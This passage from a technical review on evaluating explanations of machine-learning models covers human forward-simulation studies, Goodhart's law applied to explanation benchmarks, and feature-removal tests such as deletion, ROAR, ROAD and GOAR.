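The last two systems received nearly the same ratings, although one led to more than three times as many correct predictions. The unchecked language model was also rated much higher than the raw output, which did at least as well on predictions. The ratings aren't wrong, since relevance and fluency are not supposed to measure faithfulness. But anyone who used them to choose an explanation could choose one that is well written but false, as can happen with human raters.

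Using the language model as a user is more promising, since the score depends on whether its predictions match the game-playing model's actual behaviour, not on its opinion of the explanation. However, each explanation gets its own set of predictions, so an explanation that makes only simple claims may get an easier test. A language model may also answer from general knowledge instead of the explanation. Kim and colleagues found this risk with familiar tabular datasets, where a language model can often guess the outcome without learning anything about the model being explained.

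When a language model stands in for a human user, a high score shows only that the model could use the explanation. The model may pick out a condition buried in a long paragraph that a busy doctor would miss, and it doesn't see a coloured heat map in which long words stand out. Such substitutes could cheaply weed out explanations that don't support correct predictions, but testing whether the remaining ones help doctors or loan applicants still requires an experiment with those people.

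## Whether more accurate explanations help people understand a model

When developers report that a new explainer scores higher on a computed test of faithfulness, they usually assume that its users will benefit. They are assuming both that a higher score means the explanation describes the model more accurately, and that a more accurate description helps users understand the model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that many studies have examined the first assumption, but the second remains largely untested.

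A more accurate explanation may not help people understand a model better, for several reasons. Readers may not notice an error in a less accurate explanation, or may not look at the part that contains it. They may also learn a useful rule from an explanation that is only roughly right. And an explanation can be too detailed to follow. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) give the extreme example of a complete list of a classifier's parameters.

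### How forward simulation works

To test the link to the reader, researchers need a measure of understanding that doesn't depend on whether people like the explanation. The usual choice is forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran it in four steps:

1. Participants study 16 inputs with their correct labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
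2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They study the original 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the model's output for the same new inputs as in step 2.

If the explanations helped, accuracy should be higher in step 4 than in step 2. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calls this difference, accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without them, the "simulatability gain". Hase and Bansal also ran a counterfactual version, in which participants saw an input, the model's prediction for it and an altered copy, then predicted the model's output for the copy. In the second round, they also got an explanation of the original prediction.

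People might do better in step 4 simply because they have had more practice, so Colin and colleagues gave each participant only one condition, with or without explanations, and compared the groups. They also hid the explanations during the test. Otherwise, an explainer that coloured every image green for one class and red for the other would let people predict every output without learning anything about how the model works. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), by contrast, defines forward simulation as predicting an output from an input and its explanation. Two studies can therefore use the same name for tests that differ in whether participants see the explanation.

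Prior knowledge is another problem. If a model classifies 95% of animal photographs correctly, anyone who recognises the animals can predict 95% of its outputs without an explanation. Experimenters can prevent this by choosing test images so that the model is wrong on half of them, or by using data that nobody has intuitions about.

With these precautions, a high score shows that someone can predict the model's outputs on inputs like those in the test, but not that they could state the model's rule or would make better decisions with the model's help. A low score is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong, or right but hard to read.

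### An experiment with errors of known size

Earlier experiments compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones. Baer and colleagues cite one by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds with an AI's help. The participants may have just followed bad advice, so the result doesn't show what they understood about the AI. It also doesn't show whether smaller errors matter.

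Baer and colleagues simulated both the data and the AI because they needed to set the accuracy of the explanations exactly, which real models don't allow. Each input was a 200-point random walk, a curve that wanders up and down by chance, with a bump added over 30 neighbouring points. The simulated AI put the curve in class A if the bump was a peak and class B if it was a valley. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the bump was hard to find without help.

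The explanation was a heat map over the curve, with noise added to make it look like the output of a real explainer. In the fully correct condition, it highlighted the bump. In the others, the experimenters moved the highlighted region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the bump. Even a fully correct heat map showed only where to look, so participants had to discover for themselves that peaks and valleys determined the class.

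The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and lived in Britain or the United States. Each saw heat maps from only one condition. They predicted how the AI would classify 20 training curves, learning the answer after each one, and then 20 test curves without feedback. Random guessing would be right half the time on average.

| Correctness of heat map | Participants | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the right rule |
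|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% correctness than with fully correct heat maps, and 16.5 points lower at 55%. These effects are large, with a Cohen's $d$ (the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation within them) of 0.76 and 0.87. Reducing correctness from 85% to 70% also lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 8.1 points ($d = 0.51$). Reducing it from 70% to 55% lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points ($d = 0.15$), which could easily be chance.

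The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85% ($d = 0.31$), but the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. The data are compatible with both no harm and about three extra mistakes in 20.

Baer and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a threshold, somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make little difference. A simpler explanation is that participants at 70% were only 4.4 points above guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. The statistical test ruled out a further drop of 10 points, but a drop that large would have put the group well below chance. The more informative result is that moving the heat map by 30% of its width, or nine points on a 200-point curve, made it nearly useless.

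Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many of the others scored close to chance. When the heat maps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the heat maps reduced the number of people who could predict the AI well, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

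Every participant saw a heat map, so the experiment can't show whether the 70% version was unhelpful or worse than having no explanation. Real explainers may also make other errors, such as scattering high scores across irrelevant features or giving an important feature the wrong sign, and readers might cope better or worse with those than with a sideways shift.

### Predicting the AI without knowing its rule

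After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 who had predicted at least 80% of the curves with fully correct heat maps, 12 described the pattern correctly, nine described something else, such as the curve's overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to use the heat map without understanding the AI's rule, while others may have understood the rule but struggled to put an abstract shape into words, and one open-ended question can't distinguish between these possibilities.

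At 85% correctness, 17 people described the rule correctly, but only eight of them reached 80% accuracy. Baer and colleagues suggest that some short answers, such as a brief mention of "peaks", may have counted as correct without showing full understanding. Participants also saw a heat map for every test curve, and a partly misplaced one may have led even people who knew that peaks and valleys matter to pick the wrong class. The accuracy scores therefore measure both what people had learned and how well the explanation guided them during the test.

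Participants also rated the explanations on five statements, including whether they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct heat maps, the ratings correlated with participants' accuracy (0.28 to 0.43), but in the other conditions most of the correlations were close to zero. At 70% and 55% correctness, participants made predictions that were little better than guesses, yet 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood the AI, compared with 59% at full correctness.

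An older experiment found similar overconfidence with heat maps from real networks. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers used heat maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. The experimenters knew the approximate answer, and the workers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The workers were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

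### Earlier comparisons of real explainers

Other researchers have compared real explainers to see whether those with better computed scores helped people more. Colin and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 1,150 online participants, six explainers and three image tasks. Participants studied five examples, predicted the network's output for seven new images, and repeated this twice with new examples.

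The table shows each explainer's "utility", which is roughly participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a network's last convolutional layer to draw a smooth, coarse heat map. The control map highlighted eye-catching parts of the image and did not depend on the network.

| Explainer | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaf | Two species of fox |
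|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Explanations helped most on the husky task, where the network relied on the background, such as snow, rather than the animal. After the first five examples, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 77.6% of the network's outputs, compared with 55.7% for people without explanations. None of the explanation methods helped on the fox task.

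Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with the deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels and records how far the model's output falls. Faithfulness didn't explain why the explainers failed on foxes. On the other two tasks, it correlated weakly, and possibly negatively, with utility. But with only six explainers per task, a correlation has to be above 0.81 or below −0.81 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

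Real explainers also differ in more than faithfulness. Suppose a more faithful map raises readers' accuracy by 4 points, but a cluttered one lowers it by 10. An explainer that is both more faithful and more cluttered will leave readers 6 points worse off, and comparing scores will make faithfulness look harmful. Colin and colleagues found some evidence that clutter makes maps less useful. They measured each map's complexity by its size as a compressed image file, and on the husky task the simplest maps were the most useful.

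Their preferred explanation for the fox result is that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the network, but not which features of those parts it used. Knowing that the ears mattered doesn't help much if both foxes have ears and the reader can't tell what about the ears mattered. Utility was lowest on tasks where the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike. Baer and colleagues' participants had a similar difficulty because they knew where to look but had to work out what mattered there.

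Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, asked 166 graduates in information and communication technology to estimate how accurately a network classified various kinds of image. Each participant saw saliency maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation. Estimates were off by an average of 18.1 points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. Grad-CAM was significantly better than the other two, although participants' trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between methods. However, guided backpropagation had the best result on four of the seven computed scores, and Grad-CAM on only two.

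Guided backpropagation's maps hardly depend on the network's weights, so scores that rank it first probably don't measure faithfulness well. The mismatch may therefore come from how well the explanations reflect the model, rather than from how people read them. The scores also conflicted. The deletion test favoured guided backpropagation, while an insertion test, which adds the important pixels back to a blurred image, favoured Grad-CAM.

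The maps' formats may also have affected the results. Kares and colleagues showed Grad-CAM's colours on top of the photograph, LIME's regions on a faint copy of it, and guided backpropagation's lines on a blank background. These are the usual formats, and the original photograph appeared above each map, but people who saw Grad-CAM could match the map to the image with less work.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) is often cited as evidence that computed scores don't predict human performance. In its main study, 320 lay users judged whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. They saw the network's label and confidence, and usually an explanation. The explanations' computed scores had a correlation of at most 0.22 with users' accuracy. But these scores measured how well a heat map matched a box that people had drawn around the object,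 not how faithful it was to the network. Also, as few as two users saw each pairing of image and explanation, so the accuracy figures were noisy, which would weaken any correlation.

Users could often judge the label from the photograph alone. One group saw heat maps from a program that finds the most noticeable object in an image without using the network. They were right 72.1% of the time on a varied set of photographs, compared with 72.6% for users shown Grad-CAM maps. If users do as well with an unrelated map as with a real explanation, the task is unlikely to reveal small differences in faithfulness.

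Showing people three similar training images with the same label raised accuracy to 76.1% on the varied photographs, more than any heat map did, but didn't help overall with dog breeds. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heat maps, also concludes that other kinds of explanation usually outperform them. For some tasks, the kind of explanation may matter more than making a heat map more faithful.

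### What happens when developers optimise for a score

A computed score might match what people need at first, but stop matching it once developers try to maximise the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value when it becomes a target. Schuff and colleagues looked for this effect among the question-answering systems that their 75 workers rated. Ten of the 15 systems came from a public leaderboard, which ranks systems by how well their answers and supporting sentences match those chosen by human annotators.

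Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. The workers' low agreement with one another probably accounts for some of this. One artificial system returned the annotators' own answers and sentences, so its leaderboard score was a perfect 1.00. Workers rated its usability at 83.3 out of 100, behind eight other systems. One of those eight gave the correct answers but listed every available sentence as support, about 41 per question. Its leaderboard score was 0.12, but its usability rating was 85.8. With five raters per system, a gap of 2.5 points means little, but the raters clearly didn't see a difference as large as the one between the leaderboard scores.

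Schuff and colleagues then calculated the correlation between leaderboard score and ratings in sliding 12-month windows, based on when systems were submitted. The correlation fell from moderately positive to slightly positive and eventually negative, as Goodhart's law would predict. This evidence is weak because there were only ten systems over about three years, so each window contained only a few. Later systems may also have had similar scores because they were all good, and correlations tend to shrink when the systems being compared are more alike.

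These scores compare explanations with human choices, so they measure something closer to plausibility than faithfulness. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that developers could also inflate faithfulness scores. The paper examines a deletion test for text, which removes the highlighted words instead of pixels and measures how much the model's confidence drops.

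Hsia and colleagues added a second model that detects when words are missing from a text. The system uses the original classifier if the text is complete, but assigns almost no probability to its earlier prediction if the highlighted words are missing. On film reviews, this raised one explanation method's score from 0.18 to 0.89, close to the maximum, without changing the system's predictions or explanations for ordinary reviews. With the second model, randomly highlighted words scored 0.65, higher than the 0.38 LIME scored without it.

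This was a deliberate demonstration and isn't evidence that developers cheat in this way. But a developer who keeps whichever version of a model scores best could unintentionally end up with a milder form of the same behaviour. The higher score wouldn't help readers, because they would see the same explanations.

### Whether computed scores are useless

Computed scores may still be useful despite these results. When Baer and colleagues controlled correctness directly and kept the look of the heat maps the same, large errors did reduce people's ability to predict the AI. This suggests that a score that measured correctness would help people avoid badly wrong explanations. The earlier comparisons used scores that may not measure correctness, and the explainers they compared differed in many other ways.

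Kares and colleagues also found some agreement between scores and human performance. People who saw LIME or guided backpropagation maps made better estimates for the kinds of image on which those maps did well on the deletion test. With LIME, however, people made worse estimates for the kinds of image on which the maps had better insertion scores. The experiment used only 12 kinds of image, so a few unusual ones could have produced either result.

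A computed test may better predict which explanations help people if it imitates the person's task. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a program that learns to do forward simulation, which means predicting a model's outputs, in place of a person. After 16 training examples, it predicted 94.2% of outputs correctly with LIME, 89.2% with Anchors and 82.3% with no explanation. The order was the same for people in Hase and Bansal's study, who scored 81.9%, 75.8% and 70.7%.

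Three conditions would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, and the margins of error on the human figures overlap. The program also received an explanation of each input it was predicting. LIME's signed scores roughly add up to the model's output, so the program may have been using those scores to predict it. Its accuracy with LIME reached 100% after 100 examples, which is consistent with this.

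Explanations might also help people without being faithful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had language models, including GPT-4, answer yes-or-no questions and explain their answers. Human participants and other language models then predicted how the first models would answer related questions. The explanations improved both groups' predictions, even though earlier research had cast doubt on whether such explanations reflect how a model reaches its answers. The average gain was about 31 percentage points when a weaker language model made the predictions and 15 when a stronger one did, since the stronger model could already predict many of the answers without explanations. The gain also varied with how the researchers wrote the related questions.

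Suppose a model answers that Aristotle didn't use a laptop, and explains that he died long before computers existed. A reader can use this explanation to predict the model's answer about Plato, whether or not that reasoning produced the original answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats such improvements in prediction as a measure of faithfulness, while Hong and Roth treat them as a measure of usefulness. The difference depends on whether a faithful explanation has to describe the model's internal process or only its behaviour. A description of behaviour is enough for a reader who only wants to know what the model will do next.

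### Whether experiments with people are too blunt

Experiments with people can detect large effects. Colin and colleagues needed only about 30 people in each condition of the husky task to show that Grad-CAM helped. Small effects require many more people. Given the spread of scores in Baer and colleagues' two most accurate conditions, an experiment would need about 125 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6.6 points, but theirs had 51. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 600 per group.

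The number of participants needed depends on the task as well as on the explanations. Kares and colleagues detected a difference of 2.2 points in the error of people's estimates with only 166 participants in three groups, because their participants varied less. Much of the variation in Baer and colleagues' experiment came from people who never learned to use even a fully correct heat map, so better instruction might make the test more sensitive. Testing each person at several levels of correctness would also reduce the noise, but anyone who discovered the rule at one level would still know it at the next.

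A study of 50 people can miss a small average difference between two explainers. That difference may not matter to an individual user, but it could matter for a system that explains millions of decisions. Finding no significant difference therefore shouldn't count as proof that the explainers are equally good, unless the confidence interval excludes any difference large enough to matter.

It is also unclear how much real explainers differ in correctness. Baer and colleagues' results suggest that the choice between an explainer that is 85% correct and one that is 70% correct would matter, at least on a task like theirs. No experiment has yet shown whether readers would benefit from the better of two explainers that are both above 85%. Without a known correct explanation, nobody can tell which case applies to LIME and SHAP on a real model.

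## Tests that remove features and the altered inputs they create

The deletion test, also called pixel flipping, is the most common computed test of faithfulness. If a feature mattered to a prediction, removing it should change the output, and removing the features that mattered most should change it fastest. Researchers can run the test without knowing the correct explanation, because they experiment on the model itself. The main difficulty is choosing what to replace removed features with.

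### How a deletion test works

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the explainer on an input and rank the features from highest score to lowest.
2. Replace the top feature, or a small group of top features, with a filler such as zero or black.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record its output for the class it originally predicted.
4. Repeat with the next features in the ranking.
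5. Average the recorded outputs. A lower average means a faster fall and a better explanation.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, write the score as

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the input without its $k$ highest-scored features and $L$ is the largest number removed. A variant removes the lowest-scored features first, so a good explanation should keep the output high. Insertion starts from an input made only of filler and puts the highest-scored features back. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply similar ideas to text.

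The toy model $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2^2$ outputs 10 at $(2, 2)$. The gradient ranks $x_2$ first. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the output to 6, and setting $x_1$ to zero as well lowers it to 0, for an average of 3. Integrated gradients ranks $x_1$ first, so removing the features in that order gives outputs of 4 and 0, for an average of 2. Integrated gradients does better on this test because its average is lower.

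*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) describes an early version, which replaced 9 × 9 blocks of pixels with random values. Each block covered 0.157% of the image, and the results were averages over 5,040 images from each of two test sets.

The score also depends on the model's initial confidence. If two outputs start at 0.9 and 0.4 and fall by the same proportion at every step, the second gets a lower average and looks better explained. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) therefore uses only detections of similar initial confidence to compare pedestrian detectors across two kinds of data. Dividing by the initial output would be simpler but gives unstable results when the detection is weak.

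### How models respond to blanked-out inputs

A photograph with hundreds of grey pixels scattered over it is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. If the model's output falls, the cause may be the missing pixels or the model's poor handling of such an unusual image, and the deletion score doesn't distinguish between them.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered inputs differ from its training data. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that labelled 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information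 to classify most of the photographs correctly, but the original network couldn't use it.

This makes it hard to tell a good explanation from a random one. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) cites an experiment by Srinivas and colleagues in which random scores did about as well as real explainers when the highest-scored pixels were removed first. It therefore removes the lowest-scored pixels first, which tends to create fewer artefacts but tests only whether those pixels are unimportant. Gevaert and colleagues keep the usual order but stop after removing 15% of the pixels, before the image differs too much from the training data. Both precautions reduce the problem but test less of the explanation.

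### How the filler can change the winner

In the toy model, replacing a feature's value of 2 with a filler $c$ lowers the output by $3(2 - c)$ for $x_1$ and by $(2 + c)(2 - c)$ for $x_2$. The drop for $x_2$ is larger whenever $c$ is between 1 and 2, so a filler in that range reverses the result of the deletion test:

| Filler | Average output, gradient's order | Average output, integrated gradients' order | Winner |
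|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | Integrated gradients |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Tie |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.625 | Gradient |

If each feature averaged 1.5 in the data, zero and 1.5 would both be conventional replacements for a removed feature, but the choice between them would change which explainer scored better.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same instability in real networks. They scored over 15 explainers on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs and repeated the test with different fillers, including single colours, random noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the explainers changed greatly with the filler.

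They also proved that, for linear models, the optimal explanation method depends on how the features are altered. Setting a feature to zero changes the model's output by the feature's weight times its value, so gradient times input and integrated gradients are optimal. Adding noise changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal. Han and colleagues had found the same difference in their experiments.

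Other experiments show that the filler colour can change the results. In *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (2020), the proposed explainer was among the best on handwritten digits when the filler was white or grey, but did poorly when it was black. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports that filling each region of a photograph with its own average colour hid less from the classifier than using one colour everywhere. This is unsurprising, since a patchwork of average colours is still a coarse version of the photograph.

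Picard and colleagues argue that a good filler should remove information while keeping the input close to the training data. None of the existing fillers they tested did both, and those that removed more information also produced images less like the training data. Insertion's rankings changed much less with the filler, but about 80% of its score came from images far from the training data. The stable ranking may therefore mostly reflect how quickly adding each explainer's chosen pixels makes the image resemble the training data.

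Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a classifier identifies huskies by the snow behind them, and a correct explanation highlights the snow. When the test removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow to match the surroundings. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the correct explanation fails the test. Picard and colleagues instead construct an image that brings the activity in the network's penultimate layer as close to zero as possible, and use its pixels as filler. This gave a better trade-off than the standard fillers, but each network needs its own image, and the search may not find the best one.

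A test can favour an explainer even more directly by repeating its calculation. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) evaluates explanations of electrical-signal classifiers partly by blanking one short window of the signal at a time and checking whether the output falls most for the windows with the highest scores. Occlusion explainers compute their scores in the same way, and the paper warns that this measure may favour them.

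Using a different filler for the test from the explainer's is not clearly fairer. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that it introduces a bias of its own, because an attribution relative to a black image doesn't describe what happens when pixels turn grey. When the fillers match, the test can show whether the explainer correctly measures feature importance relative to that filler, but not whether that is what the user wanted to know.

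### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed to deal with strange inputs by training new models for which they are normal. Their method, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Train a model and compute an explanation for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, those with the highest scores, with the average colour of the dataset.
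3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall from the original accuracy means a better explainer.
5. Repeat with different shares of pixels, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

They tested 18 explainers and variants on three image datasets, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. They also tested a version that kept the highest-scored pixels instead of removing them. In total, they created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for about 2,700 training runs.

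The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random, on every dataset and whatever share of pixels was removed. They also did no better than a filter that detects edges without using the network. Averaging over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. But SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

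If this result is right, several widely used explainers are worse than guessing. Most later work on ROAR is about whether the explainers or the test failed.

### Whether ROAR tests the model being explained

An explainer describes one trained model, but ROAR measures the accuracy of other models, trained on altered images. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because of this difference. In their view, it measures which features are informative in the data, while explainers show which features a particular model uses.

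An experiment that Hooker and colleagues ran in support of ROAR also illustrates the objection. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. Then they removed the features in what they considered the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. When they didn't retrain the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if they had removed the informative features first, but when they did retrain it, accuracy didn't fall until they began removing the informative features.

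However, all 16 features also contained the same random noise in different amounts. A linear model can use an uninformative feature, known as a suppressor variable, to cancel the noise in an informative one, in which case it depends on both. Blanking the 12 uninformative features exposes noise that the original model had been cancelling, so some of the fall in accuracy correctly reflects what that model used. A retrained model doesn't need those 12 features, because it can cancel most of the noise with the four informative ones. Retraining therefore correctly identified the 12 features as uninformative, but misleadingly suggested that the original model didn't depend on them.

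### How the removed region can reveal the label

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with retraining. Suppose a model is trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explainer highlights the object, and ROAR replaces it with grey. The object is gone, but the retrained model can still get every answer right from the position of the grey patch. Accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives the good explainer a bad score.

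They separate the sources of information with an identity. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side is the information the altered image gives about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third, which is subtracted, is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. With a constant filler, anyone can work out the mask by looking for that colour, so the third term is close to zero and barely reduces the second.

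Rong and colleagues measured the leak by training networks on the masks alone, as black-and-white patterns with no pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks trained on masks from one version of integrated gradients reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for networks trained on the full photographs. The positions of randomly chosen pixels contain no information about the class, so this leak could help explain why real explainers did worse than random in ROAR.

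Their alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), fills each gap with values that are hard to recognise as filler. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share an edge with it have a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones have a weight of 1/12 each. If the edge-sharing neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets $4 \times 0.6/6 + 4 \times 0.3/12 = 0.5$. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise to keep a network from detecting the exact averages.

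Rong and colleagues ranked eight explainers, all versions of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, under different forms of the test. The table gives the rank correlations between the results.

| Rankings compared | Constant filler | Noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored first and lowest-scored first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-scored first and lowest-scored first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
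| With and without retraining, highest-scored first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest-scored first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now made little difference to the ranking, they dropped it, and the test went back to using the original model. This cut the time to evaluate one explainer from 3,903 seconds to 33.

Agreement between two forms of a test doesn't show that either is right, since both could share a bias. Interpolation also relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so ROAD doesn't work on tabular data. But researchers still use the idea of altering the input more carefully instead of retraining the model. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input without the content being tested, and compares the effect with the effect of deleting the same number of items at random.

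### Why blurrier maps score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, question whether a better ROAR or ROAD score means that an explanation contains more information about the model. They rely on the data processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Let $A$ be an attribution map for the image $X$, let $Z$ stand for the model and explainer that produced it, and let $\tilde{A}$ be a version of the map that somebody has blurred without looking at the model or the image. Then

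$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

The blurred map can't contain more information about the model than the original did, so if blurring improves the score, the score must be measuring something else.

An explanation map can improve its ROAR score while revealing nothing about the model. In one example, an image has two pixels, each randomly black or white, and its label is the value of the first. The maps come from different explainers or different models, and half rank the first pixel higher while half rank the second higher. Removing the higher-ranked pixel leaves the label visible in half the cases, and the best retrained model must guess in the rest, so it is right 75% of the time. If every map is replaced with a fixed one that ranks the first pixel higher, removing that pixel always destroys the label. Accuracy then falls to 50%, which improves the ROAR score even though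 the fixed map doesn't depend on the model.

They then applied two simple filters to real attribution maps. A Gaussian filter blurs the map, and max-pooling replaces each score with the highest one nearby. They made 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three shares of removed pixels. The Gaussian filter improved the average ROAR score in 76 of them, and max-pooling improved it in 74. For ROAD, the figures were 78 and 76, so the filters still improve scores when the removed pixels are filled in carefully.

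The improvements may still be deserved. Blurring adds no information, but it could turn a noisy map into a better ranking of the regions that the model used, just as averaging several noisy thermometer readings gives a better estimate of the temperature.

Their comparison of two random masks avoids this objection because neither mask contains information about the model. One removes scattered pixels, and the other removes a single rectangle of the same area. The table shows the accuracy of retrained models on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs.

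| Share removed | Scattered random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is a much better explanation. A network can guess an isolated missing pixel from the pixels around it, but it can't reconstruct a bird's head from the background. Without any filters, differences in mask blurriness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between explainers, depending on the dataset and the share removed.

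This may also explain some of the original ROAR results. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that beat random pixels, tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that just smoothing its explainer's maps raised their ROAR result to the level of two methods that had scored better. A fairer control for ROAR would use random masks as compact as the explainer's own. Song and colleagues recommend at least reporting how blurry the maps are.

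### Moving an input instead of blanking its pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing pixels at all. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in their first pixel and by 2 in their second. One explainer returns $(1, 2)$, the difference between the images, and another returns $(2, 1)$. A retrained model can tell the images apart until both pixels are removed, so ROAR gives the explainers the same score. The result also depends on the choice of coordinates. If the axes were rotated so that the images differed along only one, removing that one value would make them indistinguishable.

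In GOAR, the experimenter treats the attribution as a direction and moves the input the opposite way in small steps. Because the subtracted pattern could itself reveal the class, a diffusion model (a generator trained to remove noise from images) then makes the result look like ordinary data again. The experimenter retrains a classifier and counts how many inputs it has misclassified at the current strength or any weaker one.

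Park and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 64 features, each of which could predict the class fairly well on its own. They added increasing amounts of noise to a correct attribution. ROAR's and ROAD's scores stayed the same however much noise was added, while GOAR's got worse as the noise increased.

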